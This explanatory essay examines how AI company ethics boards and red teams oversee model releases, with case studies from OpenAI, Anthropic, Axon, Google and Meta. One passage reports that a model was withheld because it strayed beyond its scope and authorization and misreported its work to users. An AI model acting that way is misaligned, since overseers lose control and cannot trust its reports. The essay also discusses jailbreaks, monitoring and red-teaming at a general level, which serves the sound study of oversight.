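# Ethics boards and red-team exercises at AI companies: what they can and cannot guarantee

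## The release decision and the two checks on it

The release decision is an AI company's choice of whether to make a new model available, when, to whom and with which safeguards. Outsiders mostly see the outcome and a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. To show that they decided carefully, companies point to two checks. An ethics board, or a safety committee of company directors, reviews what the company plans to do. A red team, whose members often come from outside the company, tries to make the model fail or cause harm before anyone else does.

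The two checks act at different moments and on different things. Following a single model makes this easier to see.

### One model, from training to release

OpenAI released the model GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training, internal deployment, capability assessment and safeguards, roughly in the order the work was done.

As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they alternate between refining the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and testing it until it meets their specifications. They save copies called checkpoints during training, and testers always work on a particular checkpoint.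 If training continues after they finish, customers get a model that the testers never saw.

Staff often use a model well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend). According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI evaluated Astra's behaviour before widening its use in Codex, the company's programming tool. It also improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can halt them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi granted that OpenAI's steps on monitoring and alignment were "not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

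OpenAI uses a safety framework, a written policy that ties test results to required safeguards, to address what a model could do if misused. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

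OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in self-improvement, the ability to help improve AI systems. Infobae reports some of the cybersecurity results. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the model ran code of the attacker's choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In an evaluation by the outside firm Irregular, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. No model broke into a fully protected target.

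Red teams usually become involved around this stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* starts with automated tests that measure proxies for dangerous abilities. The company then weighs further evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and expensive third-party evaluations, before it judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Once the safeguards exist, red teams also try to get round them. Early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it resisted jailbreaks, the prompts and tricks that get a model past its restrictions, less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses. It also tightened the default limits on riskier security requests because of the cyber results, and it admits that this hampers some legitimate research.

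Companies typically consult a board or committee late, when the results are in and management has to decide whether to release the model. They could do so sooner, even before training starts, when more can still be changed. Some outside testers are now getting involved earlier. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors access to checkpoints, source code and training data.

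### A release has degrees

A company can release a model to varying degrees. At one extreme, it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download, but it cannot recall them afterward. It can instead keep the weights and offer access through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs use the model), which lets it add filters, block abusers or withdraw the model later. It can also release the model in stages, starting with a small group of users, limit access to people it has vetted, or restrict particular functions. At the other extreme, it can keep the model in-house.

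In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed "within scope and authorization" and how it reported its work to users. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT subscribers on several plans, but reduced the model's help with cybersecurity.

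Some companies' safety frameworks set out degrees of restriction. According to the summary by Bengio and colleagues, the South Korean company Naver may respond to an identified risk by opening a system only to authorised users, or by withholding the system until safety measures have been added. Meta's rules are to not release a model in its High tier and to stop developing one in its Critical tier.

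Whether a board or red team has stopped a release is too crude a test of its effect. It might never block a release and still limit who gets a model or what the model will do for them. Its effect is also hard to isolate, since a company may release a model in stages partly because it is short of computing capacity.

### Advice, evidence and authority

A red team reports what it could and could not get the model to do with the access, time and methods it had. This is evidence for the release decision, but it doesn't settle whether the company should ship the model. An advisory board gives its view on what the company should do, which managers can accept or ignore. Only those who can prevent the release have authority over it.

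Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. It can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations. Under its governance framework, the company "may" ask outside experts for input to help the group assess a proposed deployment.

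Above leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee provides "oversight", which could mean the power to halt a release or only the right to hear about it. One has to read the committee's written powers to find out which. When OpenAI first published its framework, it stated that leadership decides and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed this because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive.

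Ethics committees can hold authority too, at least on paper. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of NVIDIA's framework, a model with the highest of five risk scores needs a detailed risk assessment approved by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

A reasonable argument for giving management the final say is that executives answer for the company's decisions, know the product, and can act quickly. But they also answer for its revenue, which creates a conflict of interest. Giving someone else a veto reduces this problem but does not remove it, because directors can only act on what they see. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. If the managers under review also select the evidence, those who hold the veto may not use it because they do not know there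 is a reason to.

### Where the two practices come from

Ethics boards are modeled on the committees that review research on human beings. In 1972 the American public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress passed the National Research Act two years later, and institutional review boards became standard in American universities and hospitals. These boards can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and for research under the federal rules, the institution's officials cannot overrule a refusal. An AI company's ethics board copies the format without the legal force, and has only the powers that the company's own documents grant.

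*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teams to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units. Their job was more to challenge assumptions shared across the Pentagon than to break into things.

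AI red-teaming takes its name from cybersecurity, but the activity is different. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, mostly by typing prompts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that some experts regard this as closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red-teaming, because it doesn't require breaking into anything. This kind of testing also leaves out ordinary security problems, such as theft of the model.

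Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan before anyone had committed to it, whereas AI companies mostly use it to test something they have already built. If they are right, the usual kind of red team can find flaws in a model but will never ask whether the company should have made it. Within the company, only a board might ask that question.

Red-teaming is also popular for commercial reasons. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that it reassures the public, governments and investors, and that the first company to tame its products convincingly could capture the market. These incentives don't make the findings false, but they do give companies a reason to advertise the exercise whatever it turned up.

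### How red-teaming differs from a benchmark and an audit

Companies and journalists often use "red-teaming" for any kind of testing. The differences matter, because each method can miss what another would catch.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with a numerical score. Every model gets the same questions, so the results are comparable, at least until the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A red team has no fixed questions and adapts its approach to the model's responses. This lets it look for the worst case, whereas a benchmark gives an average, but it also makes the results harder to repeat. Bengio and colleagues report that the outcome can change with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use.

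An audit is a formal review of either a model's performance and effects or a company's compliance with a standard or its own policies. An auditor checking compliance could confirm that a company had run every red-team exercise it promised but learn nothing about how the model behaves under attack. That confirmation would still be useful. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, there were no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

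Penetration testing, in which specialists look for vulnerabilities in a computer system, is closer to red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) says red-teaming differs because it starts with a model of an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could exploit. A team that imagines a bored teenager will look for different weaknesses than one that imagines a state laboratory. So saying only that a company has "red-teamed" a model conveys little, and CSET warns specifically against taking it to mean the model is "safe and secure".

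### Two senses of "guarantee"

Guaranteeing safety, in the strict sense, means showing that the harm cannot occur. Testing cannot show this for a general-purpose model that accepts any text, because testers try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is low.

In the weaker sense, a guarantee means that the risk is below a stated level, with stated confidence. Let *p* be the true probability that a certain kind of request draws a harmful answer. A strict guarantee means that *p* = 0. A weaker one might be that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, for a particular version of the model with particular safeguards (the figures are illustrative). The guarantee needs the level and the confidence so that results can count against it, and the version and safeguards so that people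 know which system it covers. Assurance is justified confidence, open to checking by others, that a stated safety claim is true, and it concerns guarantees in this weaker sense.

OpenAI's governance framework is designed to meet the weaker sense and partly does. The company defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It commits not to deploy a model unless the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and to record why it thinks so and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning might fail. It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes proceeded as though the model had.

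OpenAI's framework does not put a number on "acceptable". According to Bengio and colleagues, AI developers' frameworks typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The omission is defensible, because a precise probability for a kind of disaster that has never happened may be little more than a guess. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation will be hard. The difficulty is real, but without a number an outsider has no way to tell when a company has exceeded its own limit. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established mechanism for validating, before a release, the developer's decision to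 accept a risk.

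## What an ethics board is and how one is designed

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote a company's ethical conduct. This definition is broad enough to include both a panel of professors who meet twice a year and a court-like body with a budget of $20 million. Whether such a body could keep a dangerous model off the market depends on how the company sets it up.

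Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision rules and resources. They reason from a handful of cases because too few boards exist to compare success rates. Their claims about what reduces risk are therefore informed expectations rather than measurements.

### Responsibilities

A company can ask its ethics board to advise the directors. Directors often work part-time and depend on managers' briefings, so an independent ally could help them. The ethics board can also advise on decisions made long before a release, such as what to research, how quickly to commercialise it and which investors or military partners to accept. But an ethics board can rarely force directors to act, and its advice will achieve little if they care mainly about profit or prestige.

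Overseeing releases brings the board closer to the point where harm starts. The board could set a general policy, such as releasing powerful models in stages or only through an API. It could also review each model individually. It can oversee the publication of research papers too, because people can misuse a published finding without using the model.

A board can also help assess risks. Members might point out hazards that the company has overlooked, try to bypass a safety filter themselves, or commission an audit or a red team. A red team that reported to the board would give it evidence that managers had not selected. But Schuett and colleagues point out that other teams may work less thoroughly if they count on the board to catch their mistakes. This would be worst where the board has time only for a sanity check.

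Alternatively, the board can examine how the company manages risk in general and whether it follows the law, industry standards and its own policies. Internal auditors usually do this, so a board is most useful at a company without them. The work takes rare skills and a lot of time.

Some boards interpret the company's ethical principles. A board at Google, for example, might have decided that releasing an easily misused model would breach the company's principle "be socially beneficial". Such rulings matter if they bind the company and the principles are public, so that outsiders can hold the company to them. Otherwise the company may be using the principles mainly for public relations, a practice known as ethics washing.

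Finally, a board can protect whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer finds a severe flaw and the research lead threatens to fire anyone who mentions it. A board that doesn't answer to management could take the case to the directors without exposing sensitive details to the public. Schuett and colleagues consider this role very promising but warn that a board could easily make things worse.

### Legal structure

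An external ethics board is a separate legal entity or a group of outsiders that has a contract with the company, while an internal board consists of the company's own employees.

The contract can make an external board strong by obliging the company to follow the board's decisions. Outside members also face less pressure from incentives inside the company, and one board could serve several companies and build up experience. But outsiders see only what is public and what the company chooses to send them. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to such a board, because it would limit their power.

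Employees on an internal board find information more easily because they know whom to ask and how the company really works. But senior managers can disband the board whenever they like, and members who oppose a popular launch may suffer for it. Nobody can legally enforce the board's decisions, so it has to rely on good relations with managers or, if it opposes them, with the directors.

Larger boards can divide the work. A standing deployment committee could review releases faster than the full board could, and individual members could sit in on project meetings to learn things that briefings leave out.

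### Membership

The first appointments need the most care, because the wrong members can make the whole board fail. The company's directors can choose the first members themselves or leave the choice to a formation committee with more time and expertise. After that, the board is more independent if it fills its own vacancies, because a company that keeps choosing members can gradually change the board's direction.

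Schuett and colleagues argue that removing a board member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that no member should be removed over a substantive decision. Even on the weakest board, members can sanction the company by resigning in protest.

Most of the boards they list had 10 to 20 members. A bigger board can take on more cases and draw on more backgrounds, which makes it more likely to spot an unfamiliar risk. A smaller board reaches agreement more easily, but a single conflict of interest does more damage. Directors are more likely to listen to senior members, which matters most when the board can only advise.

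Time is a harder constraint. A member who gives the board an hour or two a week can comment on a policy but cannot properly assess a complex model before its release. Full-time members could, but people with the right expertise are scarce and would need a salary. If the company pays them directly, that further weakens the board's independence.

### Decision rules

Voting rules can make it hard for a board to oppose a decision. Suppose a board of ten can object to a release only if two-thirds of its full membership votes to do so. It needs seven votes, so if three members are away, everyone present has to agree.

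Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds bias a board towards inaction. A deadlocked board blocks a model's release if the company needs its approval, but allows the release if the company may proceed unless the board objects. A board that meets quarterly, or only when the company calls a meeting, may also be unable to respond to an emergency.

A contract can make an external board's decisions legally binding, but the board still cannot physically stop a release. The worst the company faces under the contract is liability for breaking it, and it might accept that for a sufficiently valuable product. The contract may also let the company's directors override the board. A board without binding powers can still put some pressure on the company by publishing its objections, and employees who agree with it may threaten to leave, which is a serious threat where talent is scarce.

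### Resources

A board may need money for salaries, staff and outside experts. If the company pays year by year, it can use the next payment as leverage. Paying several years in advance into a separate trust weakens that leverage.

An ethics board will find it harder to secure information than money. The company may withhold facts, delay them or hide them in long documents, sometimes unintentionally. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees, because managers' reports may be too optimistic and whistleblowers' too pessimistic. Hiring outside experts can help, but an open-minded company may already have hired the same ones, and the board would then pay a lot to have work checked twice.

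That criticism applies to ethics boards generally, and Schuett and colleagues accept it. They see the board as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates what others do, and they think the duplication is worthwhile when the stakes are high.

### Outside advisory councils: Google and Axon

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google picked the eight members, planned four meetings a year and intended to publish a report summarising the discussions. The council's role was only advisory. Google closed it a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of the members.

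The AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for the police, lasted longer. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon's directors appointed the first members. The board had eleven members, who met formally twice a year and kept in informal contact between meetings. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. An outside body, the Policing Project, supplied staff, carried out research and drafted reports, which gave the board some capacity to work independently of Axon.

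Axon's ethics board had no way to make the company consult it. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without asking the board first, and nine members resigned. Later that year Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, with eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain. The council's job was to give feedback on a limited number of products.

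### Internal review bodies: Microsoft and Google DeepMind

Microsoft's Aether committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) advises the company's leadership on the opportunities and problems that AI creates. Schuett and colleagues report that it has 20 members and regularly invites engineers into its working groups. Microsoft leaves administration to a separate Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, which writes company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses of the technology.

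DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, had an Institutional Review Committee that oversaw its human rights policy and was involved in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind has since described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks.

Internal bodies like these can see far more than an outside council can, and they can raise a problem while engineers can still fix it. But the company decides who belongs to them and whether they continue to exist. They can delay a release only if management agrees to listen or has given them the authority to do so, and management can take that authority away.

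### A committee of directors: OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a formal power that the advisory bodies lack. The committee's current terms date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change, on conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Delaware obtained, and the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

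The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the model meets the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the corporation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. An internal body normally cannot bind its company by contract, but this arrangement is possible because the nonprofit and the corporation are separate legal entities.

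Neither state's conditions specify how the nonprofit selects or removes the committee's members. The nonprofit's board decides, because the committee is part of that board. The board also appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, as long as the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares.

The conditions are more specific about information. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees. He must receive everything the directors regularly receive, and any additional material they get on safety and security. This stops managers from telling the directors one thing and the chair another, but it doesn't stop them from withholding information from both. The memorandum gives these rights only to the chair.

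Perhaps more usefully, the corporation must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. In principle, the committee could have its own technical staff, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. All the committee's members were part-time.

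The coalition also pointed out that everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter sat on the corporation's board, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves. California's terms require at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2026) announced in September 2026 that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. If he stays off the corporation's board, OpenAI has met the requirement.

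OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court hears disputes under the memorandum. This gives someone outside the company a way to defend the committee's powers. The advisory councils at Google and Axon never had that protection. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing practices, but Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not connect the suit with the memorandum. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not made public the board resolution that defines the committee's authority or the wording of its approval right.

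### A trust that appoints directors: Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose a more indirect arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, who oversee the managers who run the company.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, under arrangements designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and each serves a one-year term that can be repeated. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined in 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January 2026, stepped down to work for Anthropic, so evidently nothing prevents trustees from taking a job at the company after they leave the trust.

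The trustees also advise the board and leadership on critical decisions. Under the founding terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company must notify them before it takes certain key actions. This notice gives them time to object but does not give them the power to veto the action.

The trust's main power is over the board of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the trust's directors will make up a majority, but that majority is narrow. Earlier that month, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven seats. The trust had filled three of its four, stockholders had filled the other three, and the chief executive could break a tie.

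Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that after the share sale, the seventh director can take or lose the seat only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will be a member of that committee. If both reports are right, the trust fills three seats freely and needs the founders' cooperation for the fourth.

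The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors who were willing to do it. Nor can it block a release directly. Trustees who thought a model was dangerous could warn the board and, if it ignored them, replace some of its members, but the model might have been on sale for weeks by then. The trust did elect both members of the board's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

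Stockholders may also be able to overrule the trust. Its founding terms let a large enough majority of them amend the arrangements without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* gave this as a reason to doubt that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. loops later found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it is in the trust agreement, which is not public. After reading the October filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

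A decent argument for an override is that the trustees choose their own successors, so someone should be able to stop them if they act foolishly. But the override would be most tempting when the trust was about to cost stockholders a lot of money, which might also be when the trust was doing its job.

### A tribunal for individual cases: Meta

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, but it has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model. It belongs in this comparison because it was the only ethics board with binding decisions when Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023.

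Meta put several layers between itself and the board, which had 22 members at that time. It funds a trust, and the trust funds a company that has contracts with the members. Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members. A formation committee chose the first members, and since then a committee of the board has proposed new ones, though the public may also suggest candidates. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. The board's charter lets the trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling. Meta paid the board's annual budget of $20 million several years ahead, so it could not punish an unwelcome decision by withholding the next year's money.

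The members work part-time and decide by a majority of those present. Like any external board, they depend on the company for any information that is not public.

An AI company could copy much of this, but a tribunal would be less suited to judging model releases than posts. A post is short, the facts fit in a file, and Meta can restore or delete it after the ruling. The evidence on a new model may run to hundreds of pages of technical results, and a company can't recall published weights. Meta also loses very little when it is overruled on one post, while an AI company would give up much more by letting outsiders block its main product.

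### Is a committee of directors an ethics board?

A committee of a company's directors can be an ethics board under the definition at the start of this section, which depends on the body's purpose. OpenAI's committee qualifies because it exists to oversee safety, whereas a directors' committee on executive pay would not. Still, Schuett and colleagues mostly picture an ethics board as a separate body that advises the directors and reports to their risk committee. Directors already have authority over managers, while a separate board has to obtain it from the company. But a separate board need not share the directors' legal duties.

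In an ordinary company, directors owe those duties to the company and its stockholders. They can still stop a dangerous release if it would hurt the business through lawsuits, regulatory action or angry customers. But if the harm would fall on strangers and never affect the company, their duties give them little ground for refusing a profitable launch. An ethics board exists largely to protect those strangers, which a directors' committee cannot easily do if its members owe their duties to the company alone.

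Public benefit corporations give safety some protection from financial pressure. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but they can still decide against safety. OpenAI's terms are stricter. On safety and security issues, the California Attorney General's memorandum requires directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests.

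Much then depends on what counts as a safety question. A director who sits on both of OpenAI's boards must ignore profit when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but may weigh it when deciding whether to spend more on marketing. Bringing a launch forward by a month could be either kind of decision. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it tells the two apart. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their duties from the corporation's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

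A legal scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) doubts that any of this constrains directors more than the old rules did in 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit directors already owed their duty to the mission when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, that year. He soon returned, and the directors most concerned about safety left. The scholar thinks the dismissal was an attempt to increase safety that ended up reducing it.

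That is a fair objection to relying on duties alone, since a duty doesn't give directors judgement or allies. But a duty does let them refuse a profitable release without betraying the people they legally serve, and it can give an outsider standing to complain. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries include everyone.

The table compares the five forms. It describes the arrangements at Google, Axon, Microsoft, DeepMind and Meta up to 2023, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic as of late 2026.

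| Form | Who appoints members | Who can dismiss them | What they see | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory council (Google's ATEAC, Axon's ethics board) | The company | The company can close the council | Public information and what the company shares | No |
| Internal review body (Microsoft's Aether, DeepMind's review committee) | The company | The company | Some internal information by default, more through colleagues | Only with management's backing |
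| Directors' committee (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee) | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board | The chair sees what the corporation's directors see, including on safety | Yes |
| Trust that appoints directors (Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust) | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Unclear, as the trust agreement is not public; terms last one year | Advance notice of certain key actions | No, but they can replace directors |
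| Tribunal for individual cases (Meta's Oversight Board) | Trustees whom Meta appoints | The trustees, but not over a ruling | Public information and what Meta shares | No, they rule only on content |

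## Whether boards have stopped or changed releases

A board with the formal power to block a release may still be unable to use it. Its members have to hear about the release before the company has committed to it, and they need information from someone other than the managers whose plan they are judging. Enough of them must also be willing to object, which is less likely if the company chose them or if the product is popular. If the company can close the board after an objection, replace its members or wait for them to resign, the board may be able to object only once.

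These four conditions (notice, independent information, a willing majority and survival) also matter for advisory boards. A board that meets all four can achieve a lot without a veto, but a veto doesn't help a board that learns of a product after its launch.

Most of the cases below date from 2019 to 2023. Several rest on accounts from anonymous sources or from people who lost the argument, and companies have disputed some of the details.

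### Axon and face recognition

Axon followed its ethics board's advice on face recognition in 2019. After a year of meetings, the board concluded in the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019) that face recognition was too unreliable to justify putting it on police body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women than men, and more with people of color than white people. The board asked Axon not to develop face matching, which compares a face with those in a database. According to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, the company agreed, though Complex quotes its chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying somewhat more guardedly that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

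Board members sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers and reported that the company had never refused them information. One member, Tracy Ann Kosa, also served as an ombudsperson, so employees could bring ethical concerns to the board without going through their managers. In one early case, members learned of a product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. They attributed the short notice to the usual rush of briefing a new board, and Axon began planning meetings around its product timelines.

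But Axon had told the board that nobody at the company was working on putting face matching into a product, so the board headed off something Axon might have built later rather than something it was about to sell. The result still matters. The board itself argued that companies should consult early because changing a design becomes more expensive over time, and early advice that works will often stop a product before anyone starts building it.

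The agreement lasted six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Sentinel Colorado reports that Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy, especially for people with darker skin. Barry Friedman, a law professor and former chair of the ethics board, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations.

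The trial had other problems. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week. Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they only had to submit an assessment. Axon may be right that the technology is now good enough to test, but the board that had set the conditions for reconsidering it was gone.

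### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's board broke up over a Taser-equipped drone. For more than a year it had considered a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might let an officer avoid firing a gun. In the spring of 2022, its twelve members voted eight to four against the pilot. They knew Axon could proceed anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need. They were starting to write a public report when a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas.

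On June 2, less than ten days after the shooting, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, along with cameras streaming live video. The board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman recalls begging Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, a blog post, quotes the news site Protocol as reporting that the board had two days' notice of the announcement. Axon had apparently already made the decision by then.

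Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that their role was advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but they could not accept Axon bypassing its commitment to consult them. Axon paused the Taser drone project the same day. Balsamo (2022) reports in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Smith said he had meant to start a conversation about a possible solution, and that he thought it unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

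The board had a majority willing to object and had studied the pilot closely, but it had no real notice of the plan for schools. Its vote didn't stop Axon. The resignations probably helped stop it, given their timing, but the announcement had also alarmed people outside the company, and the two effects are hard to separate. Resigning is an awkward source of power because members can do it only once and lose their access to the company when they do.

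Axon remained interested in the idea. In April 2023 it still described robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. The Markup reports that Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by its 2022–2023 annual report. It had also removed the old board's reports from its website. An Axon executive vice president led the replacement council, which had not published any reports or operating principles on the site. The objection had therefore delayed the product for at least a year, but the dispute had also ended the old board.

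### Google's outside council

Google closed its external council, ATEAC, on April 4, 2019, before any dispute over a product arose. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) had announced the council on March 26, with its first meeting due in April.

One of the eight members, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. Mobile World Live reports that he did not think the council was the "right forum" for such questions. Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, was also a member, and hundreds of employees signed a petition to remove her over her positions on gay and transgender people. Some critics also objected to a member who headed a drone company with links to the US military.

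The council collapsed over its membership before it had given any advice, so the case does not prove that Google would not tolerate ethical advice, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Google might have preserved the council by consulting employees before choosing the members, or by replacing those who left. Instead it dissolved the council, which was easy because only Google's own announcement obliged it to continue.

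Google's employees had more influence. Time notes that a staff rebellion in 2018 made Google retreat from a military contract, and that the company wrote its AI principles afterwards. Google later set up ATEAC to help apply them.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

The argument over Bard, Google's first public chatbot, was about what the decision-makers got to read. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google was in a hurry to respond. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cites a New York Times report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. Schuett and colleagues also note Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

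In March 2023, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group recommended against releasing Bard, because they worried about false and dangerous answers. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed this recommendation from the risk evaluation and played down the risks.

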